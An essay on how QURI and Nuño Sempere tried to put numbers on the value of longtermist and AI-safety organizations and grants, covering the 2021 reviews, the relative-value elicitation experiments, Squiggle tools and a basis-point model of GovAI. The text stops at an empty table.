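# QURI and Nuño Sempere's numerical estimates of what AI-safety organizations are worth

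## QURI and the 2021 reviews of longtermist organizations

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. People who hold it often give money or devote their careers to reducing existential risk, the probability of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Many of them think advanced AI is the largest source of that risk. Donors can look up estimates of what malaria charities achieve per dollar, but they have had very few such estimates for AI-policy institutes. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, made some of the first serious attempts to produce them.

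Ozzie Gooen started QURI in 2019 to work on forecasting and on software for reasoning under uncertainty. He had already built Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells hold probability distributions, which QURI's *About* page dates to 2016. Nuño Sempere was QURI's full-time researcher for a few years and wrote the evaluations described here. He now runs Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale risks. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site where most of this work appeared, QURI had received a little over $850,000 from its two main funders by June 2022. In 2026 QURI stopped doing new research, though it keeps its main software running, and Gooen left for Google DeepMind.

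The model to imitate was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does at charities with well-studied programs, such as giving out bed nets. It expresses the results in common terms so that it can rank the charities. The method involves both counterfactual value, which is the difference something made compared with what would have happened without it, and marginal value, which is what one more person or dollar adds, as opposed to the average over all of them.

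Longtermists need their own unit for estimating what an organization is worth. Some later estimates use the microdoom, a one-in-a-million absolute probability of existential catastrophe. Others use the basis point, a reduction in existential risk of 0.01 percentage points, which equals 100 microdooms. Still others give relative values, stating how many times as valuable one item is as another. Nearly all of these figures are Fermi estimates, rough numbers made by multiplying a few guessed quantities.

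Because the guesses are so uncertain, QURI built Squiggle, a programming language that calculates with distributions instead of single numbers. Typing "1 to 10" in Squiggle creates a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a 90% interval from 1 to 10, leaving a 5% chance of a value below 1 and 5% of one above 10. The median is about 3.2, the geometric mean of the two ends, but the average is about 4.0 because the distribution has a long right tail. The gap between the median and the average becomes much larger with wider ranges.

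### Twelve organizations and no ranking

In June 2021, Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, reviewed twelve groups to see how useful a "quantified evaluation" format could be for longtermist work. Nine are in the main text:

- the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies food supply after a catastrophe
- the UK's All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations
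- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank
- the Future of Life Institute
- the discussion site LessWrong
- the research group Rethink Priorities
- the Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance
- the careers adviser 80,000 Hours

An appendix contains three reviews that Sempere trusted less, covering the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Global Priorities Institute. Each review lists questions that an evaluator would have to answer, then gives tentative answers. The whole project took him between two weeks and a month of part-time work.

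The post has little on AI-safety research groups. To keep the job manageable, Sempere mostly left out "meta" organizations, such as grantmaking funds, and organizations already covered in a yearly survey of the AI-alignment literature by a reviewer writing as Larks. As a result, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established alignment group, is mentioned only as the employer of people who post on LessWrong. The post discusses AI mainly in connection with policy (CSET and the Future of Life Institute) and in a few lines on the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute.

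The post also gives no impact figure for any of the twelve organizations. Sempere had hoped for GiveWell-style estimates, "just many, many orders of magnitude more uncertain", and he openly says he didn't produce them. He had no common unit for measuring impact. He considered "quality-adjusted research projects", but a good project in one area may matter far more than an equally good one elsewhere. He also mentioned the "microtopia", one millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist future, and comparing each group with the last dollar spent by Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Even with a unit chosen, someone would still have had to do the harder work of converting testimony to Congress, or a philosophy paper, into amounts of it.

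Sempere could not find even basic information for some organizations, such as ALLFED's budget or its number of full-time staff. Five of the nine people on the Future of Life Institute's core team listed other current jobs, and the Future of Humanity Institute had no recent annual review. Other groups did publish figures. The Center on Long-Term Risk expected to spend $1.83 million in 2021 on 13.7 full-time staff, and 80,000 Hours had spent about $3 million in 2020 on around 19. People who read a draft found the Center on Long-Term Risk's budget surprisingly large, but it was smaller per employee than that of 80,000 Hours, at roughly $134,000 against $158,000. Cost per employee is no use to a donor without some measure of what employees produce.

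80,000 Hours came closest to having such a measure. It counted career changes, weighted by importance, but warned that they probably captured only a minority of its value. Sempere reported that he had made large errors in practice when he estimated a total by measuring the visible part and dividing by a guess at its share. For example, if the visible part is worth 10 units and its share is between 10% and 40%, the total could be anywhere from 25 to 100 units, depending on the guess.

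He also saw a problem that better data would not solve. Longtermists expect to do more good partly because they choose projects whose results are hard to measure and that other donors avoid. An evaluator who favors measurable results will tend to rate those projects lower.

### ALLFED against AI safety

ALLFED was the only organization with a model of its own impact that Sempere could examine in detail. The Guesstimate model combines the chance of a nuclear war or similar catastrophe, the damage it would do to humanity's long-term future, and the fraction of that damage that prior work on emergency foods would prevent. It then compares the benefit per dollar with that of spending on AI risk. ALLFED's version gave about 95% confidence that a marginal dollar did more good at ALLFED than in AI safety, and about 60% confidence that the hundred-millionth dollar did.

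With his own inputs, Sempere got roughly 50% and 15%. He endorsed the 50% but not the 15%, and thought his real view was probably higher than 15%. He thought the original 95% looked badly calibrated, but that the case for someone working on the problem had held up better than he expected under unfavorable inputs. Both points seem fair. However, these percentages give only the chance that food work comes out ahead, not by how much. Even at 50%, either side could have a much higher expected value.

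David Denkenberger, who led ALLFED, replied in the comments with a small worked example. Take a 10% chance of full-scale nuclear war over thirty years, a 10% loss of humanity's long-term potential if it comes, and preparation that prevents half of that loss:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

The last factor is half of a tenth of humanity's future, but Sempere had pictured it as half of the whole future, which sounded absurd. He conceded his mistake and raised the top of his own range for the fraction prevented, from 5% to 15%. He corrected the Guesstimate model but not the post, so the published 50% and 15% are based on inputs he had abandoned.

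A second disagreement, about cost, may matter more. ALLFED assumed that preparation would cost $30 million to $200 million, while Sempere assumed $50 million to $50 billion. He had imagined factories running before the disaster, whereas Denkenberger's plan was for countries to convert paper mills afterward. The geometric means of the two ranges are about $77 million and $1.6 billion, which differ by a factor of twenty. When asked, Sempere guessed that the cheaper plan would achieve two to ten times less than the one he had imagined. By that guess, it would still be two to ten times better per dollar, so updating his estimate would have moved it back toward ALLFED's, though he never reported a new percentage.

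Sempere and Denkenberger still disagreed about how much early spending could reduce the harm from a catastrophe. Sempere doubted that $100 million spent in 1980 could have made the COVID-19 pandemic or the 2008 financial crisis even 10% less bad. Denkenberger answered that governments had already put billions into pandemic preparedness, while he could find nobody preparing to feed whole populations through several years without harvests, and that the first money spent on a problem usually does the most good. This is a decent argument for high returns, but it doesn't resolve Sempere's other worry, that institutions would not remember the plan when they needed it.

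### Turning votes into researchers

For LessWrong, Sempere tried something cruder. He treated 100 votes on posts as equivalent to two weeks of a researcher's time. Posts received about 40,000 votes in 2020, so:

40,000 ÷ 100 × 2 weeks = 800 researcher-weeks.

He called this 200 researcher-months, or 17 researcher-years. Dividing the weeks by 52 gives 15.4 years, but he counted every month as four weeks. LessWrong had about six staff, so each seemed to produce nearly three researchers' worth of output.

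The result depends heavily on the exchange rate between votes and working time, and Sempere didn't show how he arrived at it. If 100 votes correspond to about four working days instead of ten, the surplus disappears. The estimate also includes research that would have happened without the site. Employees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote about a quarter of the most upvoted posts, and they would presumably have done that research anyway. Removing that quarter leaves about 12.5 researcher-years. If two thirds of all the posts would have appeared elsewhere, the site's contribution falls below the size of its own staff. Sempere called the question of what would have happened without the site a key open one. He presented the arithmetic as a check on his intuition, and it is too uncertain to be used for much more. One commenter gave evidence of a benefit that votes don't measure.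 He had come to AI safety in 2019 with a full-time job and no obvious credentials, started posting on LessWrong, and now worked on the subject full-time.

### Whether very wide ranges can guide a choice

Sempere gives the best defense of making these estimates in a footnote. He compares a hypothetical organization A, which produces between 1 and 10^6 units of value for a given amount of resources, with an organization B, which produces between 0.01 and 10^3. He held that one should still choose A, even though both ranges are extremely wide and overlap heavily.

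His claim holds if the ranges are independent lognormal 90% intervals, as in Squiggle. In powers of ten, A is centered on 3 with a standard deviation of 3 ÷ 1.645 = 1.82, and B is centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5 ÷ 1.645 = 1.52. Their difference is centered on 2.5 with a standard deviation of √(1.82² + 1.52²) = 2.37. Zero is 1.05 standard deviations below that center, so A beats B about 85% of the time, and a donor who followed the rule would choose wrongly about one time in seven.

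A's advantage is even larger in the averages, about 6.8 million units against 1,400. But each average is above the top of its own 90% interval, so comparing expected values depends on the extreme tail, the part of the distribution that the estimator thought about least.

The 85% assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, and correlation can move it in either direction. If the same overestimate of AI risk inflates both A and B, it cancels out of the comparison, and with a correlation of 0.8, A is worth more about 99% of the time. But suppose A does technical research, which is valuable if alignment turns out to be tractable, and B campaigns for a pause, which is valuable if it doesn't. The errors may then be negatively correlated, and at −0.8, A's chance drops to about 78%. A shared overestimate is more misleading when either organization is compared with something outside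 the field, such as bed nets, because it doesn't cancel and makes both longtermist options look too good.

Ranges that are too narrow do more harm. If the true standard deviations are twice as large, A's chance of beating B falls to 70%, and it approaches 50% as they grow. The centers can be wrong too. A's middle estimate is about 316 times B's, but people who model their own organization could easily be off by a factor of a few hundred after multiplying several optimistic guesses. ALLFED's 95% changed greatly when someone else filled in the cells.

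### Judgment calls, borrowed judgments and mistakes

The harshest review was of CSER. Sempere skimmed the past research of the people on its website and sorted them by "alignment", roughly whether they worked on things he thought valuable. He counted about 5 aligned researchers, 4 he was unsure of, and 14 he called unaligned or unproductive. That makes 22% aligned, or 39% if the 4 he was unsure of are included. Readers of the draft told him this was "almost unfairly subjective", which he quoted in the post.

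Sempere had labeled the section "unmitigated inside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI timelines, asked what that meant. Sempere explained that CSER's leaders presumably thought their work was worthwhile and knew more about it than he did, so perhaps he should have averaged his view with theirs, but he hadn't. Kokotajlo pointed out that the same was true of every organization on the list. Sempere agreed, and said he had thought of it in this case because his verdict was so negative. Nobody in that exchange raised another problem with the headcount, which is that the share of staff who look promising is a poor guide to an institute's worth if a few researchers produce most of a field's value, as many people in this debate believe.

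For other organizations, Sempere deferred too much to outside judgments. He admitted to "relying on status as a lagging indicator of quality" for the Future of Humanity Institute. For CSET, he relied on Open Philanthropy's grants of $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in early 2021. Without them, he wrote, he would still have guessed that the work was valuable but would have been fairly unsure whether it was a comparatively good bet. Open Philanthropy may well have had private information that justified the grants, but a review that relies on them doesn't give donors an independent opinion of Open Philanthropy's choices.

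Michael Aird, who had worked at two of the reviewed organizations and as a grantmaker, asked who the reviews were for. He noted that small donors in this field could often do better by giving to a specialist fund, and that Sempere had written little about which groups could use more money. Sempere answered that he mainly wanted to find out whether such evaluations could be done, to learn about the field, and to show what QURI could do, and that he was not trying to hold organizations to account. Gooen added that he cared less about funding decisions under $1 million than about where talent and very large sums would go, and that he hoped others would eventually do most of this work, independently of the big organizations. The post makes sense as a pilot, but it was never finished as advice to donors, and Sempere warned against using it for real decisions.

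The comments improved the review by adding information that Sempere could have gotten with a message or two. Linch Zhang of Rethink Priorities put the size of its longtermist team at about 1.9 full-time years of work for 2021, or 3 with interns and a volunteer. David Manheim explained that the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team was larger than its web page suggested. Denkenberger could not find the inquiry about ALLFED's budget, and Sempere thought he had probably mixed up two web domains.

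Sempere kept count of the mistakes in his earlier evaluations. Before the reviews, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) looked at what became of past grants from a fund for longtermist projects. Gooen had suggested the evaluation, and Sempere worked from public information without contacting the grantees. He counted 2 significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones across 24 grants. An earlier attempt to estimate the relative impact of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least 3 of them. At those rates, 8% and 30%, a set of twelve reviews would contain one to four significant errors, and the misreading of ALLFED's model is one such error.

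### The missing evaluator

Two years later, Eevee (2023) asked the forum *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* Larks, whose surveys Sempere had tried not to duplicate, had stopped by then because the work had become huge and "somewhat painful", and he could not tell how many people it helped. Gooen mostly blamed incentives. He said that a handful of funders supplied most of the money, that people who would make strong evaluators preferred to make grants or do the research themselves, and that few people in such a friendly field wanted to publish candid criticism.

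Others thought the task itself was the obstacle. A commenter, CEvans, argued that longtermist work has no concrete feedback loops. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, objected that his own project had plenty, such as how well a method finds known viruses in sequencing data. CEvans replied that getting from there to a reduction in existential risk takes several more guesses, and that feedback on those is far harder to get. Stuart Buck went further, arguing that no evidence will ever confirm the probabilities involved, so one can justify any grant by adjusting them. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought rough numbers were better than "just trust us". He improvised one by multiplying a 4% chance of passing an AI law by a 1-percentage-point cut in risk to get 400 microdooms.

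Buck's objection is correct, but it applies equally to grants that nobody quantifies. Funders have to choose either way, and writing down an estimate lets others correct it. When Larsen writes down 4%, for example, someone who knows legislatures can tell him it should be 0.4%.

AI safety still had no equivalent of GiveWell in late 2026. When Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public cost-effectiveness figures, Michael Dickens first answered that nobody had made any, then corrected himself and cited Sempere's 2021 models as the only ones he knew of. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy added that estimates in AI safety become outdated quickly because research agendas can fall out of fashion within a few years. Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. The funding platform Manifund considered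 producing public estimates, and by April 2026 it had published one analysis, of AI-safety YouTubers. A separate attempt for Manifund, *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, took about twenty hours and produced a typology and a list of thirteen groups. Six of the groups were seeking donations, and the evaluator was unsure how to rank even those.

The closest thing to an evaluator is a public directory of AI-safety projects seeking funding, which Brooks (2026) announced in April 2026 in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, along with a $1 million grant round to test it. The directory lists reviewers' top picks with their reasons, which may well help a newcomer more than an unreliable number would, but it does not rate the projects on a common scale. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page still directs donors concerned with catastrophic risk to pooled funds run by specialists, because the field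 moves fast and impact is hard to measure. Giving What We Can had not yet evaluated the Transformative AI Fund, which launched in August 2026 as the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, but planned to do so once the fund had a track record, most likely in early 2027.

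## Comparing grants and research with each other: the relative values experiments

Sempere's 2021 reviews stalled partly because he had no unit in which to state impact. Relative values offered a way to build one. Someone who can't say how much good a paper did may still be willing to say it did ten times as much as another, and enough of these ratios would put every item on one scale. In March 2022, Sempere tried this with six researchers whose judgment he respected (*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere 2022). He hoped their answers would agree closely enough to define a unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how the group would rate a new project, and funders could pay accordingly.

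### Fifteen documents, two at a time

The six were Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Gooen. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory. The documents included Sempere's own reviews of longtermist organizations.

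Participants used an app that showed two documents at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The app picked the pairs by merge sort, which orders small pieces of a list and then merges them by comparing the items at the front of each. This takes far fewer comparisons than covering all 105 possible pairs (Leech made 36), and it rules out circular rankings in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

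Fourteen ratios would be enough to link 15 documents, so the remaining answers work as second opinions. To combine them, Sempere fixed the value of one document at 1. He chose *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how measures fail once people optimize for them. For every other document he traced each chain of comparisons that led steadily up or steadily down to that paper, multiplied the ratios along the chain, and took the geometric mean of the results. In his example, document B connects to document A in three ways:

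- 3 × 2 × 10 = 60
- 5 × 4 = 20
- a direct answer of 25

The geometric mean of 60, 20 and 25 is (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31, so B is worth about 31 times as much as A. A geometric mean suits ratios because it treats answers ten times too high and ten times too low as equally large errors.

The six ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, with exceptions such as a forum question that Zhang had written himself, which he rated well and Yagudin thought nearly worthless. But the ranges of their values differed widely. Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he valued his top document at about 126,000 times his bottom one. Leech's covered 12.6, a ratio of about 4 trillion. The average was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

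Individual participants' answers were also inconsistent. Yagudin rated one document at 2 times the value of a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at 2 times a fourth. That implies a ratio of 400 between the first and the last, but he gave 33 when he compared them directly. Leech tried to be consistent, but one of his ratios still came to 10 or 50,000 depending on which comparisons were used to calculate it. Sempere had expected the group's average to be a good guess at the truth, but he now worried about "garbage in, garbage out". Some of the noise came from his instructions, which didn't specify whether "value" meant counterfactual or total value.

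Hauke Hillebrandt, commenting on the post, cited an argument that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of five or so. Leech thought a gap of 11 orders of magnitude was easy to justify. He compared a stub article on the forum's wiki with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk. He estimated that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important, and contained 1,000 times fewer new points, for a combined factor of 10^11. These factors leave out what would have happened without the book. If someone else would have made the same case two years later, the book's counterfactual value is much smaller than one would guess from its readership.

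Zhang raised the most serious objection. He said he had very little intuition for the counterfactual impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the impact depends on whether something very specific happened, such as a funder changing one decision after reading a report. He added that this might just be an excuse for his poor rankings. I suspect it isn't, because nobody can work out what happened in 15 such cases in an hour or two.

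### Each answer as a difference plus noise

Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalyzed the same answers with a simple statistical model. If someone says that item *i* is worth some number of times as much as item *j*, then

log(stated ratio) = log(value of *i*) − log(value of *j*) + noise.

This is a linear regression, and it works for any set of questions that links all the items. Ryan Carey had suggested much the same method in the comments on Sempere's post. The regression uses each answer once, whereas in Sempere's method one careless answer affects every chain that includes it.

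The difference affects the most alarming figure, the range of Leech's values. Sempere's method gave a range of 12.6 orders of magnitude. Moss's fitted values run from −12 to 8 in natural logarithms, or about 8.7 orders of magnitude. Nearly four of the 12.6 orders of magnitude therefore seem to come from the averaging in Sempere's method and not from Leech's opinions.

The size of the noise measures inconsistency. For five of the six it was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's was 2.22, a factor of about 9, although Sempere had described him as generally consistent. Four extreme answers explain the discrepancy, and when Moss removed them Leech's noise fell to 0.87.

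Moss was impressed by how well the raters agreed. His index of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for the whole group, 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin, and only 0.40 for Leech and Moorhouse. Moss's summary is fairer than Sempere's gloomy one, but his index is calculated from the logarithms of values that differ by many orders of magnitude, so two people can score well and still differ by a factor of 100 on a particular document. Even in the combined estimate, Shannon's paper was worth anywhere from 44 to 10,740 times as much as the Goodhart paper.

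Sempere had proposed that participants revise their answers until they were consistent. Moss instead advised having them answer each pair afresh, repeating some questions, and using the regression to average the answers. That is good advice if the errors are independent. But if all six people are judging documents by their fame, more answers will make the estimates more precise without removing that shared bias.

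### Nine grants, estimated twice

Leech had suggested that the raters discuss their largest disagreements and then rate everything again. Sempere used this procedure in a second experiment, which he published in September 2022 as *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla took part again, joined by the AI-safety researcher Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant. They valued nine grants, including $100,000 to the forecasting group AI Impacts, $1,145,000 for safety research at UC Berkeley, and $429,770 to Oxford for the work of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

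The instructions were clearer this time. Participants estimated the counterfactual value of each grant, looking back from 2022. A grant to an excellent project could therefore be worth little if the project would have found the money elsewhere. Participants gave ranges in Squiggle's notation instead of single numbers.

Each participant was supposed to estimate everything twice, once with the comparison app and once with a tree. In the tree, participants compared the grants in a category with one reference grant, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One participant also guessed that such a year reduced existential risk by 0.03%, or 3 basis points if that meant percentage points. A guess like this makes it possible to convert all the ratios into absolute units, but any error in the guess affects every converted figure.

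Sempere was very surprised by how often the two methods disagreed, and wrote in a heading that the same researcher's estimates "did not tend to overlap". In his published table, however, most of them did. Five researchers used both methods on nine grants, and the two 90% intervals overlapped in 26 of the 45 cases. The other 19 cases were split 6, 2, 5, 5 and 1 among the five researchers. The methods disagreed most often on the Stanford grant, for research on machine-learning security, where four of the five researchers gave two intervals that did not overlap.

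Nineteen is still far too many. If a person's errors are as large as the stated intervals imply and the two methods err independently, two intervals of equal width should fail to overlap about 2% of the time, or once in 45 pairs. This is because they fail to overlap only when their centers are more than 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations apart, and the gap between the centers has a standard deviation √2 = 1.41 times that of a single estimate. For 19 pairs to fail to overlap, the real errors would have to be nearly three times as large as the stated ones, on a logarithmic scale.

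Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow, since many covered only one order of magnitude. He suggested that some participants had given ranges for a grant's expected value instead of its actual value. That could explain the narrow ranges, but it doesn't explain why the two methods' results disagreed, because both would still have been estimates of the same expected value.

After seeing their two sets of estimates, participants gave a first best guess, scaled so that the nine grants added up to 100. Many of them put most of the value in a single grant. One gave the Oxford grant 71 points and the next-highest, scholarships for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, 21.2, a ratio of about 3.3. The Oxford grant was at most 11% of the money, so by that estimate it was also very good value for money. Many participants saw several other grants as close to worthless, and they disagreed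 about how harmful a grant could be. Negative values also made it impossible to take a geometric mean, which requires positive numbers.

### An hour of discussion

About a month later, participants discussed the grants one by one for an hour, then again divided roughly 100 units of value among them. This time they mostly agreed. For one grant, the narrowest of the six final ranges was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000, while another ran from −16 to 54. All six overlapped, which pleased Sempere, but only between 48 and 54. The widest covers four orders of magnitude and would overlap with nearly anything, and the one that starts below zero includes the possibility that the grant did harm.

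It is also hard to tell how much the discussion changed anyone's estimates. Sempere recorded means for the first guesses and medians for the final ones, which he called an accident. The two can differ greatly when estimates are skewed.

Discussion could have improved the estimates by spreading facts. One person may know that a grantee quit the field, or that a seminar series had no audience, and the others should update on hearing it. Discussion could also have produced agreement through deference or social pressure. Sempere considered both possibilities and concluded that the convergence was weak evidence of accuracy. He cited Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that rational people with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing. But the theorem doesn't show that people who agree are rational, and they may simply have listened to the same confident speaker. One participant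 missed the discussion and only read the notes, and that person's ranges also mostly agreed with the others'. This is slight evidence against social pressure during the discussion, though the participant could have picked up a shared mistake from the notes. Sempere suggested a better test, in which a separate group would make independent estimates and compare them with these.

Another common influence was a briefing on the grants that Sempere had circulated beforehand, which contained some of his own opinions. Some participants complained about this, while others found the opinions useful. Sempere admitted that the briefing might have anchored people but wasn't very worried, since nobody minds when forecasters anchor on an accurate base rate. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had commented on a draft, disagreed. He would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and he pointed out that Sempere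 naturally thought the anchor was accurate because the opinions were his own. Lifland is right, because a view on whether a grant went well is part of what the experiment was trying to measure, not a frequency that anyone can check. Sempere wrote that if he ran the experiment again, he would keep the briefing closer to facts and sources and encourage participants to make their own judgments before looking at anyone's opinions.

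The exercise took 20 to 40 hours in total, or about 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant by Sempere's calculation. He guessed that effective altruist funders made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, so evaluating them all this way would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time people. Lifland was more interested in studying whole organizations and research agendas in depth. Sempere had moved partly in that direction. He now favored quick ratios for small decisions and explicit models of how a project reduces risk for more important ones. In the same post, he tried such a model on the Centre for the Governance of AI.

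### A program that returns ratios

Sempere thought ratios might be a good format for storing estimates even if quick questioning was a poor way to get them. Gooen developed this idea in 2023 under the name "relative value functions". A modeler writes a short program that takes the names of two items and returns a probability distribution for the value of the first divided by the value of the second. The modeler writes only about one line per item, and the program can then fill in a table comparing every item with every other.

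The main benefit is that the program tracks correlations. In Gooen's example, someone values $1 given to an average person at 0.001 to 100 quality-adjusted minutes of life, because incomes vary and the exchange rate between money and health is very uncertain. The same person values $5 at 0.005 to 500. A reader who sees only those two ranges and treats them as independent will conclude that $1 has about a one-third chance of being worth more than $5 (37% for lognormals), and that the ratio between them could lie anywhere from 0.0015 to 17,000.

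$5 is worth about five times as much as $1, or slightly less if each extra dollar helps a little less than the one before. The program gets this right because it draws thousands of random values for the uncertain exchange rate and uses the same draws for both items, so the exchange rate cancels when it divides one item's value by the other's. Similarly, a grantmaker comparing two grants for AI policy work may know quite well which think tank is better, even though nobody knows what AI policy work is worth in basis points.

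A single ratio doesn't work when a value may be zero or negative. Dividing by a value close to zero gives enormous numbers, and a ratio of 2 can mean either that both items are good or that both are harmful. In Gooen's example, two modelers agree on the ratio between two clean-meat projects, but one believes both do net harm. He suggested returning the two values together as a joint distribution, which fixes the problem but makes the output harder to read. The format also requires people who can write the code, and software to store and display the results.

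Commenters had trouble working out what the table added. Mart asked what decisions a reader should make with it, and noticed that any single row of the tables in QURI's demonstration app was enough to generate all the others. Gooen answered that publishing one row, in one unit, works only if the correlations are included, and that people who publish lists of values almost never include them. Each cell, he said, gives the ratio of one item's value to another's. David Johnston asked whether a single utility function lay behind the table. Gooen replied that the table was a way of presenting one, and that the hard part was storing the information.

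So relative value functions are mainly a better way to keep track of guesses, which is useful but doesn't make the guesses any better. Mart also worried about contradictions, such as valuing an apple and a banana at five cherries each and then an apple at two bananas. Gooen replied that code makes consistency easy. It does, but it can also hide uncertainty. The gap between Yagudin's 400 and 33 showed how uncertain he was. A program containing only his three smaller ratios would have returned 400, with no sign that he would have given a different answer if asked.

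### A survey in units of researchers

The best-known later attempt to value AI-safety work in relative terms used a single unit: one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS, which trains people for the field. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, published on August 21, 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) reported how many such researchers various other things were worth, according to readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking. He received 61 responses and kept 50, mostly dropping people who had failed a comprehension question.

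The median respondent's answers implied that a researcher was worth $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. Readers calculated other ratios from the medians, and these give the following values:

| Item | Value in technical researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical AI policy person | 0.7 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Good video explainer | 2 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
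| Extraordinary AI policy person | 15 |
| Large AI company's safety orientation, improved by 5 percentage points | 20 |
| US AI policy, improved by 5 percentage points | 65 |

One commenter found it absurd that improving US government AI policy by 5 points was worth only 13 academics, or about $8.1 million. Alexander mostly agreed, but noted that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so $8 million might buy such an improvement. The two may have had different improvements in mind. The survey defined 5 points as moving the center of the range of possible policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile, by each respondent's own idea of a good outcome. A respondent who expects nearly all likely policies to be about equally bad would place very little value on that shift.

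The figure of 13 academics also illustrates Gooen's point about lost correlations. It comes from dividing one median by another, and the result can be far from what most respondents believe. Suppose three people value the policy improvement at 10, 65 and 200 researchers, and an academic at 10, 1 and 5 researchers. The medians are 65 and 5, so the improvement comes out at 13 academics. But the three people's own ratios are 1, 65 and 40, with a median of 40.

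Alexander had rounded the median to $100,000, which a commenter familiar with MATS's costs said was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. Another commenter objected to treating this as a strong case for funding MATS, because the last person admitted is worse than the typical graduate and others had already paid to bring most participants that far. Alexander recommended the results only as "a very rough starting point".

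### Language models as estimators

In 2023 Gooen suggested that language models might write relative value functions, or even do all the estimating. QURI later built Squiggle AI, which Gooen (2025) described in *Introducing Squiggle AI*. It takes a question in plain English, has Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a Squiggle program to answer it, and sends any errors back to Claude to fix. A run cost 10 to 35 cents and usually took less than three minutes. Gooen found that building a Squiggle model took him 10 to 30 minutes with the tool, down from two or three hours. In the months before the launch, 30 people outside QURI ran it 168 times.

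It usually produced a cost-effectiveness model for one question, sometimes comparing a few options. For example, it estimated that $1 billion would buy 8 million years of healthy life through the Against Malaria Foundation and 9,000 through restoring Notre-Dame. Gooen had no quantitative measure of the models' quality. He warned that they were often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and that separate runs on the same question often reached very different results. The human raters showed the same weakness in 2022, but here it can be detected by repeating runs at 35 cents each.

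QURI never announced using these tools to build a relative value table for AI-safety grants. Gooen's forum posts from mid-2024 onward were about other topics, including a tool that uses language models to critique blog posts and a proposal for sampling a model's judgments many times to see how much they vary. QURI still runs Squiggle's online platform, so anyone can use it to build such a table. Models have improved a lot since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so writing the code should no longer be much of an obstacle.

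## The Centre for the Governance of AI in basis points of risk

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, and trains people to work in the field. It began at Oxford and is now an independent nonprofit. One of the nine grants in Sempere's second experiment funded its work. He used GovAI to try out the main alternative to ratios, an explicit model of how an organization reduces existential risk. The model takes up only a few lines of *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, and he called its inputs "very quick numbers".

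### From five guesses to 8.1 basis points

GovAI had published an account of how it expected to have an impact, partly by getting people into positions where they could put safety strategies into practice. Sempere applied this to DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, and guessed:

- a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, before 2030
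- a 30% chance that, if so, this happens in Britain
- a 90% chance that, if so, DeepMind is the builder
- a 50% chance that it then goes well, which GovAI's efforts raise to 55%

The first three guesses give the probability of the scenario, and the last gives GovAI's effect within it:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.0324

0.0324 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 16.2 basis points.

Sempere reported 8.1 basis points, exactly half as much. His figure results from also multiplying by the initial 50%. That would be right if GovAI raised the odds by 5% of their starting value, from 50% to 52.5%, but he wrote 55%.

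Sempere called the five-point rise the key number. He based it mostly on the fact that GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, had become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. He admitted that this method was very crude, and could imagine a better estimate being anywhere from under 0.5 points to more than 5. At 0.5 points, the result would be 1.6 basis points.

### The same model with ranges

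He then rewrote the model in Squiggle, replacing each guess with a 90% interval. The code cuts off values above 1, since a probability can't exceed 100%. The last column shows the average of each distribution after the cut.

| Step | Single guess | 90% interval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
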